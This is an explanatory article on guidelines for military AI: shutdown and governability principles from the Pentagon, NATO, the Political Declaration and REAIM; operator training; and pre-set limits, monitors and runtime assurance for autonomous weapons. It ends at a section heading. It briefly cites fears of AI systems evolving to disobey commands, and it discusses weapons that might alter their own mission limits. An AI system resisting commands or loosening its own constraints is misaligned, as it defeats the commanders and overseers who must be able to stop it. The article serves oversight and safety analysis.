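# Guidelines for the safe deployment of military AI: shutdown, operator training and binding rules

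## What the guidelines cover and what they say

Guidelines for the safe deployment of military AI are principles and political commitments on how armed forces should build, test and use artificial intelligence. Defence ministries, military alliances and groups of states have issued several since 2019. Two recurring ideas are that people should be able to stop a system that malfunctions and that its users should understand what it can and cannot do. None of the guidelines creates a legal duty, and they differ in how firmly they commit a military to either idea.

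### Three kinds of system

Armed forces use AI weapons, AI software that advises people, and general-purpose language models, and each raises different questions about shutdown and training.

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until there is something to strike. It is autonomous if its software selects the targets, and semi-autonomous if, once activated, it engages only targets or specific target groups that a person has selected. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study-group paper, expect that future loitering munitions may reprioritise their targets as the tactical situation changes. The United States is reorganising its forces with such weapons in mind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed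 an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the guidance that followed two months later.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets or actions to people, who then act on its output. The best-known American example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to recognise and classify targets in battlefield data with neural networks. Palantir later took over the project, and Mishra and colleagues describe the resulting Maven Smart System as a flagship of NATO's intelligence and surveillance programme. Such software does not fire weapons itself, so its errors do harm when a person acts on them.

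General-purpose language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, are the newest kind of AI in military use. Several of the large developers at first banned military use of their models and then lifted the ban, which allowed armed forces to license a commercial product instead of building their own. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon had so much classified work running on Anthropic's models that moving it elsewhere required a project with a deadline. The same language model can summarise intelligence and draft a supply plan. That range of uses fits poorly with the demand, made in almost all the guidelines, that a military AI system should have an explicit, well-defined use.

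### Guidelines, directives and binding rules

Documents about military AI differ in who must obey them and who can set them aside. A guideline is a published principle or political commitment that creates no legal duty. A government that disregards one may lose credibility with its allies, but nobody can take it to court for doing so. An internal directive binds a state's own forces, and an officer who ignores it can face discipline. The state's leaders can change or waive it, and other states have no say. The best-known example is US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. A binding rule is a duty under a treaty, customary international law or a national statute, and a defence minister cannot set it aside alone.

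These categories do not indicate how strict the wording is. A precise directive may constrain a programme manager more than a vague treaty article does. A guideline also does not replace existing law. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary on a US-led guideline that Steene helped to develop, points out that the guideline neither adds to nor alters any state's legal obligations. The fundamental principles of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, bind every state whether or not it has endorsed the guideline.

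### How governability entered policy

A system is governable if its users can notice unintended behaviour and stop it. To disengage a system is to break off a particular action or attack while leaving the system on. To deactivate it is to switch off the system, or its ability to use force, until a person restores it. If a loitering munition dives towards a school bus, an operator can disengage it to abort the dive, but it will go back to searching, perhaps with the same fault that made it mistake the bus for a target. Deactivating the munition also ends the search. Most guidelines join the two verbs with "or" and leave the choice to whoever designs or uses the system.

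The word entered American defence policy with the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* of October 2019. The Board was a panel of outside technology experts that advised the Pentagon, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The Pentagon had asked it for principles in July 2018. According to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?*, the Board consulted more than 100 people, from retired generals to human rights lawyers, went through almost 200 pages of public comments and ran a wargame using classified information.

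The Defense Innovation Board proposed that the Pentagon's use of AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Broadly, the first four principles require that people stay answerable for what AI systems do, developers avoid unintended bias, technical experts understand how the systems work, and testers check each system within a defined domain of use. The governable principle covers failures that happen despite these measures. The board reasoned that AI systems will sometimes fail, and may do so "in surprising ways", so engineers have to plan for a system leaving the domain they built it for.

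The Board changed the wording of this principle on the morning it adopted it. The draft required AI systems to be able to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that showed unintended escalatory or other behaviour. Read literally, that describes a machine that diagnoses its own faults and shuts down whatever is causing them, which Breaking Defense judged to be beyond the AI of the time. The amended version called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". One member, the computer scientist Danny Hillis, had insisted on including the word "human". Another, a vice-president at Google, thought the draft already allowed for human shutdown, and he stressed the automated kind. He explained that the automatic cut-off could be simple. Conventional software with predictable if-then rules could monitor the less predictable AI,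 or hardware could make certain actions physically impossible, much as a mechanism in early fighter planes kept the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in the way.

The Board did not insist that a human always be able to intervene, because the system would then have to run slowly enough for a human to follow. In many cases that would defeat the purpose of having it. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* describes the public debate as centering on this point. The Board settled on an off switch that might have to trip automatically.

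The Defense Innovation Board also stopped short of demanding that every AI system have a complete off switch. It observed in a footnote that the military already has systems without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, so a higher bar for AI could constrain the department. An artillery shell is one example, but the gunner fixes its path at the moment of firing, whereas an autonomous weapon may select its target long after anyone last looked at the area. The precedent is therefore a fair excuse for a munition in its last seconds of flight, but weaker for one that is still searching. In the same footnote, the board concedes that fears of AI systems evolving to disobey commands "are not unreasonable".

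### What the Pentagon changed

On 24 February 2020 the Pentagon adopted a reworded version of the five principles. The governable principle in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* differs from the Board's version in four places.

The most debated change is the removal of "human or automated". The remaining wording is "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", which doesn't specify who or what would disengage them. The department also removed "escalatory" and replaced "unintended harm or disruption" with the broader "unintended consequences". It changed the Board's "should be designed and engineered" to a statement that the department "will design and engineer" its AI in this way, which is firmer and identifies who must do the work.

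Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* singled out the removal of the words "human or automated" as potentially contentious, because the phrase had been a compromise over whether to require a way for humans to stop a system. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences to lawyers adapting the language for the department. He said the "spirit and intent" had survived.

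The deletion changes little in strict logic. The Board had written "human *or* automated", so a weapon with only an automatic cut-off or only a manual switch would have met its version, and either would still comply with the Pentagon's. But the adopted sentence removes the wording that let a reviewer ask a contractor which of the two routes a design used and why it lacked the other. In substance, it returns to the draft that Hillis had objected to.

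Dropping "escalatory" has a similar effect. The principle still covers unintended escalation, which is a form of unintended behaviour, but nothing in the adopted text reminds a programme office to look for the specific danger the Board had in mind. The Board was concerned that AI systems could interact with an adversary's systems faster than leaders could find a way to back down. It had pointed to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices hit a preset threshold, and had suggested military counterparts such as caps on the force a system may use.

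By contrast, the Pentagon broadened the Board's wording in one revision, changing "technical experts" to "relevant personnel" in the statement about who should have an appropriate understanding of AI systems. Air Force Times reported that Shanahan presented this as going further than the Board had. The change matters for training because operators and commanders are relevant personnel, but few of them are technical experts. Elsewhere in its document, however, the Board had written that operators and commanders must learn how a system works and how to use it safely, and it had recommended training programmes throughout the department.

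Neither version sets a standard that a tester could measure, such as a time within which a system must stop or a rate of missed faults that would count as failure. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told PBS that she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and that the word "appropriate", which recurs in them, was open to many readings. Shanahan said the department kept them broad on purpose, because specific restrictions could go out of date and limit soldiers too much. He has a point, since the text covers both combat and non-combat systems, and no single stopping time could suit both a missile and a maintenance scheduler. But this breadth means the principle constrains a given system only once somebody has turned it into figures for that system.

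That kind of work has been short of staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Outsiders may also find the department's AI work harder to follow. President Trump ordered a rebranding that turned the department's main AI office into the Super Intelligence Office, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging it to keep publishing the kind of information it had supplied before.

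### Later voluntary texts

NATO took up the idea quickly. In a November 2020 article, NATO (2020) presented governability as an example of a principle that implies specific design requirements, because engineers would have to build in the means to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate the system. The alliance's first AI strategy followed in 2021 with six principles of responsible use, including governability. In it, NATO and its members committed to AI applications that allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for "steps, such as disengagement or deactivation", when a system shows unintended behaviour. The words "such as" make stopping the system one option among several, so a member state could respond to a fault by, say, restricting the system's tasks and still keep to the principle. None of the six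 principles requires any training.

The revised strategy of July 2024 lists the same six principles by name without rewording them. In it, NATO noted generative AI and multi-purpose models, aimed for an AI-ready workforce across the alliance, and called for testing facilities that can judge whether an application is safe to use under the principles. NATO left the 2021 demand for "explicit, well-defined use cases" unchanged, although the revision contrasts narrow AI, designed for specific tasks, with models that serve many purposes. NATO still presents the two strategies together as its current AI policy.

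In February 2023, the US State Department issued a declaration on military AI for other governments to endorse. The first version, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, stayed close to the Pentagon principle: states "should design and engineer" military AI with the ability to disengage or deactivate errant systems. By November, after work with allies and partners, the wording was less strict. In the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states should implement "appropriate safeguards" against failures, "such as" the ability to detect problems and to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Shutdown is thus one example of a response, and the ability to respond is one example of a safeguard.

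Steene and Jenks explain that the wording is loose because "military AI capabilities" in this text include finance, payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons and battlefield decision support. They say that safeguards should increase with the harm a failure could do, and that some belong in design and development, well before anyone uses the system. They give the example of space-launch vehicles, on which AI-enabled monitoring can trigger self-destruction faster than a person watching a screen. So one of the people behind the Declaration thinks automated stopping can be safer than relying on a person. But because one sentence covers so much, a state that fields an autonomous weapon without any means of deactivation has not clearly departed from it, and can argue that its other safeguards were appropriate.

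The paragraph on training changed in the opposite direction between February and November. Both versions call on states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its capabilities and limitations and can judge when to use it. The final version adds a purpose, "to mitigate the risk of automation bias", which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But elsewhere the final version omits a phrase from the February version about "appropriate levels of human judgment".

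The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring governments together with companies, universities and civil society, have produced a parallel series of documents. The Call to Action from the first summit, in The Hague (REAIM, 2023), stresses "appropriate safeguards and human oversight", bearing in mind that people have limited time and capacity. It also recognises that military users of AI should understand a system's characteristics and limits, and that this requires education and training, including on how far to rely on the system. The Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit (REAIM, 2024) singles out AI-enabled weapons and decision-support systems for combat operations for particular attention. It provides for safeguards to reduce the risk of malfunctions. It says little about training. Participants commit to further discussion of a long list of measures, which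 includes "comprehensive training programs".

Pathways to Action, from the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, has the most concrete training clause of any of these texts. It calls for operators and those above them in the chain of command to go through "a structured training and familiarisation phase before operational use", and for relevant personnel to take part in developing and testing systems. It also states that decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it, and lists fatigue among the factors that affect how much human involvement is appropriate. The document drew less support than those of the first two summits, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

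None of the three REAIM documents mentions disengaging or deactivating anything. The omission is most noticeable in the 2026 text, which names "loss of control" as a risk of military AI and lists audit trails, incident reports and risk assessments among its remedies.

| Text | On stopping a system | On training and understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | "Human or automated" disengagement or deactivation | Technical experts understand the system; separate advice to set up training programmes |
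| Department of Defense, 2020 | Ability to disengage or deactivate | "Relevant personnel" understand the system |
| NATO, 2021 | Ability to take steps, "such as" disengagement or deactivation | No training duty in the principles |
| NATO, 2024 revision | 2021 principle kept, not reworded | Aim of an AI-ready workforce |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Safeguards and human oversight; no mention of stopping | Users need education and training, including on reliance |
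| Political Declaration, 2023 | Safeguards, with disengaging or deactivating as an example | Train users and approvers, partly against automation bias |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Safeguards against malfunctions; no mention of stopping | Further discussion of training programmes, among other measures |
| REAIM Pathways, 2026 | No mention of stopping | Structured training phase before operational use |

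Over these seven years, the wording on shutdown has mostly become weaker and the wording on training mostly stronger. Different bodies wrote the texts for different audiences, and a later text does not repeal an earlier one, so this change does not show that armed forces are giving up on off switches. A more likely explanation is that training is easier to agree on. A promise to train operators does not rule out any weapon, but a firm promise that every system can be stopped would rule out some designs, including munitions that cut contact with their operators after launch.

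### Four demands in one principle

The governable principle combines several tasks that different people do at different times. Together with the neighbouring principles on defined uses and on understanding, it requires four things: limiting the system, detecting when it goes wrong, stopping it, and keeping competent people in charge. The following sections examine each in turn.

The limits on a system's use have to be set first, because its behaviour can only be judged unintended if the designers and the commander have stated what they intend. In the Pentagon's text, that statement is the "intended functions" in the governable principle and the "explicit, well-defined uses" in the reliable one. For a weapon, it would include where the weapon may operate, for how long and against which targets.

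Detection means that a person or another piece of software compares what the system is doing with those limits while it is running. The Defense Innovation Board wanted high-risk systems to detect when they had drifted outside their intended domain, and then either request guidance from a human operator or halt. Requesting guidance requires a working communications link and an operator with time to answer. Halting requires neither, but it is only safe if engineers have worked out beforehand what the system does when it halts. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot simply do nothing.

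Shutdown is the guidelines' most explicit requirement, and it depends on the others. A deactivation command is of little use if nobody notices the fault or the command cannot reach the weapon.

The guidelines differ in where they call for competent people. NATO includes "appropriate human-machine interaction" in its governability principle, the Pentagon divides the subject between its responsible and traceable principles, and the Political Declaration gives training its own paragraph. The requirement applies equally to the operator, who runs or supervises the system during use, and the commander, who authorises its use and answers for it. The operator has to recognise a fault and act on it, often within seconds. The commander has to understand the system's limits well enough to decide beforehand whether to use it at all.

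## Limits set before a system is released

Limits set before release are the first safeguard because they hold even if nobody notices a fault, has a working radio or reacts in time. For example, a loitering munition that loses contact with its operator will still run out of fuel, and it still carries only one warhead.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the think tank CNAS, divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do in a given environment and the ability to correct it when it does something else. An operator who is out of contact with the system cannot correct it and must rely on prediction. Limits on area and time make prediction easier, because a weapon that can search one valley for ten minutes will encounter fewer unexpected situations than one that can search a province all afternoon.

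### How much damage before a person regains control

Scharre's central measure is damage potential, the harm a faulty system could do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. For a weapon, this depends on how dangerous its warhead and type of target are, how long a fault goes uncorrected, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it has and how far it can reach. Damage potential is separate from the probability of a fault. Scharre grants that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but argues that its rare failures could do much more damage because no person approves each attack.

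He compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and a person has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both mistake civilian radars for military ones, the HARM would hit a civilian radar only if one lay within its seeker's narrow view during the short flight. The Harpy would have over thirty times as long to find one and a much larger area to search. Each could destroy only one wrong target, but a reusable drone with the same targeting software and several missiles could continue until it had fired them all.

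Testing lowers the chance of such a fault but cannot remove it. Scharre imagines a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces at each encounter. A large campaign could involve millions of encounters, and each million would produce about 100 such attacks.

Systems that run the same software can also share a fault. Thousands of munitions could fail in the same way at once, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake together. Scharre cites a fault that testing had not revealed, which shut down the onboard computers of eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific.

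Suppose each of ten munitions has a 1% chance of failing on a mission. The chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 100 billion billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 100 if one software flaw causes every failure. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a test report that gives only the average would not show this difference. A commander therefore has to limit the total damage that all weapons of one type could do, as well as the damage each could do.

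Few autonomous weapons existed in 2016, so Scharre had no record of accidents with them and relied on analogies with jets, reactors and other complex machines. This makes any estimate of how often failures will happen less reliable, but it does not affect the upper limit on the harm, which depends on the weapon's ammunition and reach.

### Five kinds of limit

A target limit restricts the kinds of object a weapon may attack. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, describes the usual method in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Recognition software compares what the sensors detect with a library of approved targets, and the weapon attacks only what matches. One of his examples is CAPTOR, an American naval mine from 1979 that lay anchored in deep water and released a torpedo at hostile submarines. Work considers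 its risk of unintended engagements extremely low because its sonar ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

On land, a target library is less reliable. Scharre describes an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified static-like patterns as animals or objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Even a correctly matched radar can be the wrong target, because the library entry doesn't describe a hospital next to it. A HARM's operator can consider what is near the particular radar, but a Harpy's operator can judge only the area in general. People also misidentify targets. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces to misidentification, mostly by human operators. Software may therefore be better than a tired soldier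 at recognising a tank but no help in judging what surrounds it.

An area limit is usually a geofence. Software compares the weapon's position with a stored boundary, and turns the weapon back or blocks its attack outside that boundary. On a gun, a mechanical stop can keep the turret from swinging towards friendly positions. A geofence depends on an accurate position. An enemy who transmits false satellite-navigation signals can shift the computed position, so that a munition attacks outside the boundary while its software places it inside. Staff can also enter the wrong coordinates. A geofence does not keep people out of the area, so a bus can drive in after the commander has checked it.

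A time limit ends the search after a set period, ideally the period for which the commander's information about the area stays accurate. A software timer can enforce it, with fuel or battery life as an outer limit that no software fault can extend. Fuel is a crude limit, though, because the area a weapon can search depends on how far it has to fly first. LOCAAS, an American loitering munition designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. When targets were closer, it had fuel left to search a larger area. The US military tested it successfully but never fielded it because, Work explains, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer.

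The ammunition on board limits how many engagements a weapon can carry out. A software counter can set a lower limit, after which the weapon holds fire until a person authorises more. At the 2026 Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Norway's delegate called such reauthorisation "a very practical way" to keep the outcome in line with what the commander intended (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A counter on each weapon does not limit a swarm as a whole, however, since twenty munitions with one attack each can still make twenty attacks. A counter that shares software with the targeting function may also fail along with it. A separate circuit that cuts power to the trigger avoids this shared failure.

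The remaining limit bars the system from changing its own mission parameters, so that it cannot loosen the other four. Designers can store the parameters in a file that the targeting software can read but not alter, require an authorised person's cryptographic signature for any change, and switch off machine learning during the mission. A munition could still reorder the targets on its approved list, but it could not add a new type of target or extend its search.

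Locking a weapon's software fails if an attacker breaks the lock or if the lock covers too little. If only the boundary and timer are fixed, a neural network that keeps learning in flight could still start to classify lorries as tanks. At the Geneva talks, Israel opposed a rule that a person must carry out or authorise every such modification. Its delegate wanted to forbid only modifications that would violate IHL, arguing that lawful updates may occur within preset constraints without anyone's involvement at the time. That version would be much harder to verify. An inspector can check whether a weapon is able to rewrite its target list, but the legality of a particular rewrite depends on the attack that follows.

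### Ten munitions and one gun

The most important limit depends on the weapon. For example, a fault could make two units' weapons treat civilian cars as military vehicles in an area with many cars. One unit has launched ten loitering munitions, each with a single warhead and two hours of fuel. The other has an automatic gun with 1,500 rounds that fires a 30-round burst every three seconds.

In the worst case, the number of wrong attacks is the smallest of four numbers: the attacks the weapon's ammunition allows, the attacks it can make before a timer or a person stops it, the objects within reach that match its faulty target description, and any set cap on engagements. With these invented figures, the results would be as follows.

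| Limits in force | Ten munitions | Automatic gun |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition only | 10 | 50 |
| Ammunition and a one-hour timer | 10 | 50 |
| Ammunition and a cap of three attacks per weapon | 10 | 3 |
| Ammunition, with only two munitions in the air until the unit has seen the results | 2 | Not applicable |

The number of munitions limits the harm they can do. The timer doesn't reduce the worst-case harm if an hour is long enough for each munition to find a car. The unit can limit the harm further by launching fewer munitions at a time. Scharre points out that operators who see a Harpy go wrong can stop launching more, but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

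The gun's magazine is too large to offer much protection, since the gun can make all 50 attacks in two and a half minutes. A person who needs 15 seconds to notice the fault and stop the gun does so after about five attacks. The cap stops it after three, without anyone having to react.

But a defensive gun has to deal with many incoming missiles at once. Scharre counts more than 30 countries with air and missile defences that can run automatically for this reason, and a gun that paused after three bursts might let the fourth missile through. A stricter limit on targets would suit it better. A separate speed filter that blocked fire at anything moving no faster than a car would still let the gun engage missiles. The gun's short range also helps, because its crew may be able to see or clear everything it can hit. The munitions can travel much further, so they depend more on a geofence.

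### The time-and-area clause of Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense sets time and area limits in an internal directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised Directive 3000.09. It requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match the intentions of commander and operator. Systems that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The 2012 version, as Work quotes it, mentioned only the time frame.

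The clause requires a weapon that has lost contact with its operator, and so cannot get further instructions, to stop. However, it sets no numerical limits. Compliance depends on what the commander intended, so a weapon that searches a whole province for a day complies if the commander meant it to. The clause also doesn't specify a maximum number of engagements, although its reference to other "operational constraints" leaves room for one. The directive excludes mines, so it would not cover a weapon like CAPTOR.

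Asking the operator also has drawbacks. Work acknowledges that a data link could have solved the problem with LOCAAS, but it would have made the munition more expensive and introduced new vulnerabilities.

The wording may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, another Washington think tank. CSIS wants the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs many drones at once. Limits on single drones would do little to restrain such software, because it could send another drone whenever one ran out of ammunition.

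A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to warn against weakening the existing safeguards, including geographic limits. Gallego (2026) feared friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such incidents, so that host countries would restrict American access to bases. An easily spoofed geofence would give them one way to do this.

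### Control over effects

Limits set in advance also matter legally. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), told the Geneva meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ICRC derives this from existing rules, which require those who use a weapon to be able to anticipate, direct and limit what it does.

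An operator who has a video feed and an abort button but doesn't know who lives in the area has some control over the weapon but little over its effects. A commander can control the effects without any link to the munition by sending it to search an empty stretch of desert for ten minutes with only military radars in its target library.

The ICRC insists that all autonomous weapons need limits on the area and duration of their use, but it does not propose a maximum that would suit every weapon. It also wants their targets restricted to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house, by contrast, becomes a lawful target if fighters use it, but it may have returned to civilian use by the time a munition arrives.

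Norway's delegate pointed out that limits alone will not always be enough, because the law requires constant care during an attack, including reassessing a judgement made before activation when circumstances change. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, because an air-defence crew may have only seconds. Norway replied that people need only be able to apply a judgement whenever the law requires one, not to have constant direct control. A weapon without a link therefore needs limits tight enough that little can change before it stops.

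### Moving and unexpected targets

The military objection is that tight limits make a weapon less useful against targets that move or appear unexpectedly. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 40 minutes, the area is four times as large. A small geofence would leave the swarm searching empty ground, while one large enough to contain every tank would probably contain many other vehicles.

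The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s had the same problem at sea. If it found nothing at the end of its flight, it searched the whole area the target ship could have reached since launch. Some work cites weapons like this as part of eight decades of safe and reliable use in combat. But this missile was never used in combat and LOCAAS never entered service, so that record provides little evidence about weapons that search wide areas for their own targets.

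Limits can allow pursuit but require a new human decision before the weapon goes beyond what the commander considered. Just Security warns that if the swarm hunts the scattered tanks on its own, it arguably breaks the chain of human judgement behind the original order. It adds that it is unclear whether the commander could be held responsible for an unlawful attack. Scharre suggests a drone that searches widely but sends an image of each target to a person for approval before it fires. This needs relatively little bandwidth, and the person could be in a nearby aircraft, within range of a jam-resistant radio.

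Work opposes a blanket requirement for real-time supervision. One American bomb releases 40 submunitions that strike within seconds, and he calculates that approving each attack would take 40 operators. He warns that such a rule could drive commanders back to less precise, unguided weapons. Yet he accepts some limits. His principles let a weapon finish an attack unsupervised only within authorised bounds of space and time, and he presents the decision not to field LOCAAS as evidence of American caution.

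Where no link is available, the reply to the military objection is weaker, and some of the tanks will escape. The commander can send another swarm once reconnaissance has found them again, but this takes more time and munitions. The extra time and munitions are easier to justify near a town than in open desert, where a wider search area endangers fewer people.

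## Detecting a malfunction and stopping the system

Stopping a malfunctioning weapon takes several steps, and if any of them fails, the weapon keeps operating. A monitor or a person must notice the fault, a person or an automated system must decide to stop the weapon, and the command must reach the component that carries it out. The weapon must then enter a safe state, which is the condition its designers want it in when it stops.

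Suppose the light changes and a loitering munition's software starts classifying delivery vans as armoured vehicles. The operator sees a van on the video feed and presses abort. A radio signal reaches the munition, and the autopilot pulls out of the dive and flies to empty ground. The fault is hard to notice because the munition's camera, processor and motor all work as built.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines failure as any "actual or perceived" loss of intended function, and its list of causes includes human error, coding errors, decoys, jamming and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Under this definition, a munition that attacks an inflatable tank has failed, as has one with a cracked circuit board.

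### Built-in tests and unfamiliar inputs

The oldest way to detect faults is a built-in test. When the system starts, and at intervals afterwards, software checks that its memory is intact, the sensors return plausible readings and duplicate computers agree. A watchdog timer is simpler. The main program has to reset a countdown several times a second, and if the program freezes, the countdown runs out and a separate circuit restarts it or shuts it down. Such tests are easy to run and good at finding broken parts, but they would miss the confusion over vans, because every part would pass.

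A second method checks whether new inputs resemble those engineers used to test the system. An image-recognition network reduces each picture to a list of numbers, and engineers record the lists that the test pictures produce. In use, software measures how far each new picture's list is from the recorded ones and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a set limit. The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for this check, as Scharre's example of the static-like patterns showed.

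However, a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can raise false alarms and miss real errors. The first snow of winter might set off the alarm on every picture even though the software still recognises tanks well. A civilian radar of the same model as a military one would not set off the alarm, even though the software could mistake it for the military one.

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy by the research centre CNA, lists 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems. Engineers can turn them into contract requirements, and commanders can use them as a checklist. One question is whether the system can tell that an object lies outside its training set. Another is whether it can keep a record of all its actions and notify the commander when it is about to depart from that record by more than a set amount. This suggests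 a third method of detection, based on behaviour. It might catch a weapon that suddenly attacks ten times as often as before, but it would also raise an alarm on the first day of an offensive, when attacking ten times as often may be correct.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance combines detection with a remedy. A complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, normally runs the system. A monitor compares the system's condition with a safety boundary. Shortly before the system would cross it, a switch hands control to a backup simple enough for engineers to verify. Engineers then have to show only that the monitor, the switch and the backup work correctly, not that the complex controller always does.

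The need for a simple backup controller is growing as AI takes on harder flying. Ryan (2026) reported in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that AI at the controls of a modified F-16 manoeuvred to intercept another jet, which it tracked with an infrared sensor. Engineers cannot test such a controller in every position two aircraft might take relative to each other, but a backup that only has to level the wings and climb is much easier to check.

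It is hard to decide when the monitor should hand control to the backup. For example, a jet that dives at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses 125 metres of height every second. If the backup needs 200 metres to level out, and sensing and switching take half a second, the monitor has to act no lower than about 260 metres above the ground. Acting at 1,000 metres would leave more margin, but it would also interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose. Engineers therefore have to know which situations the backup can recover from before they set the boundary.

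### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses the same design, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA.

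Auto GCAS software combines a terrain map with the aircraft's position to predict a collision with the ground. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, it first prompts the pilot to act and, if the pilot doesn't respond, takes control, steers the aircraft clear and hands control back. The pilot can override it, according to *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article in Defense One.

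The system entered service in 2014. Lockheed Martin (2019) credited it with saving eight F-16 pilots in its first five years, and Defense One reported a total of ten pilots in nine aircraft by August 2020. The latest count is at least 13 airmen and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). It came from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who announced in December 2026 that Israel's F-16s would get the system too.

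DefenceTalk reported a forecast, made before the system entered service, that it would save the US Air Force 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of its F-16s. The system has already saved more than 10 people, although that count may include people in other countries' aircraft.

These figures come from the organisations that built the system, and each save depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is fairly safe if an unconscious pilot's jet was seconds from the ground. The published totals leave out needless pull-ups, so they don't show how often the system interfered. Other buyers seem satisfied, since the F-35 has the system and the US Navy is about to install it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week.

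The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. A monitor for target selection is unlikely to come close to that rate, because the ground is an unusually easy hazard to monitor. Its position is fixed and mapped, it isn't disguised, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

A weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle does not cross a comparable boundary. A monitor could detect the error only by distinguishing vans from armoured vehicles, the task the complex software just got wrong. A simple monitor can only check limits that people set before release, such as the geofence, the timer and the cap on attacks. Runtime assurance can therefore keep a malfunctioning munition inside its search area, but it cannot protect a van in that area.

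### Why most alarms are false

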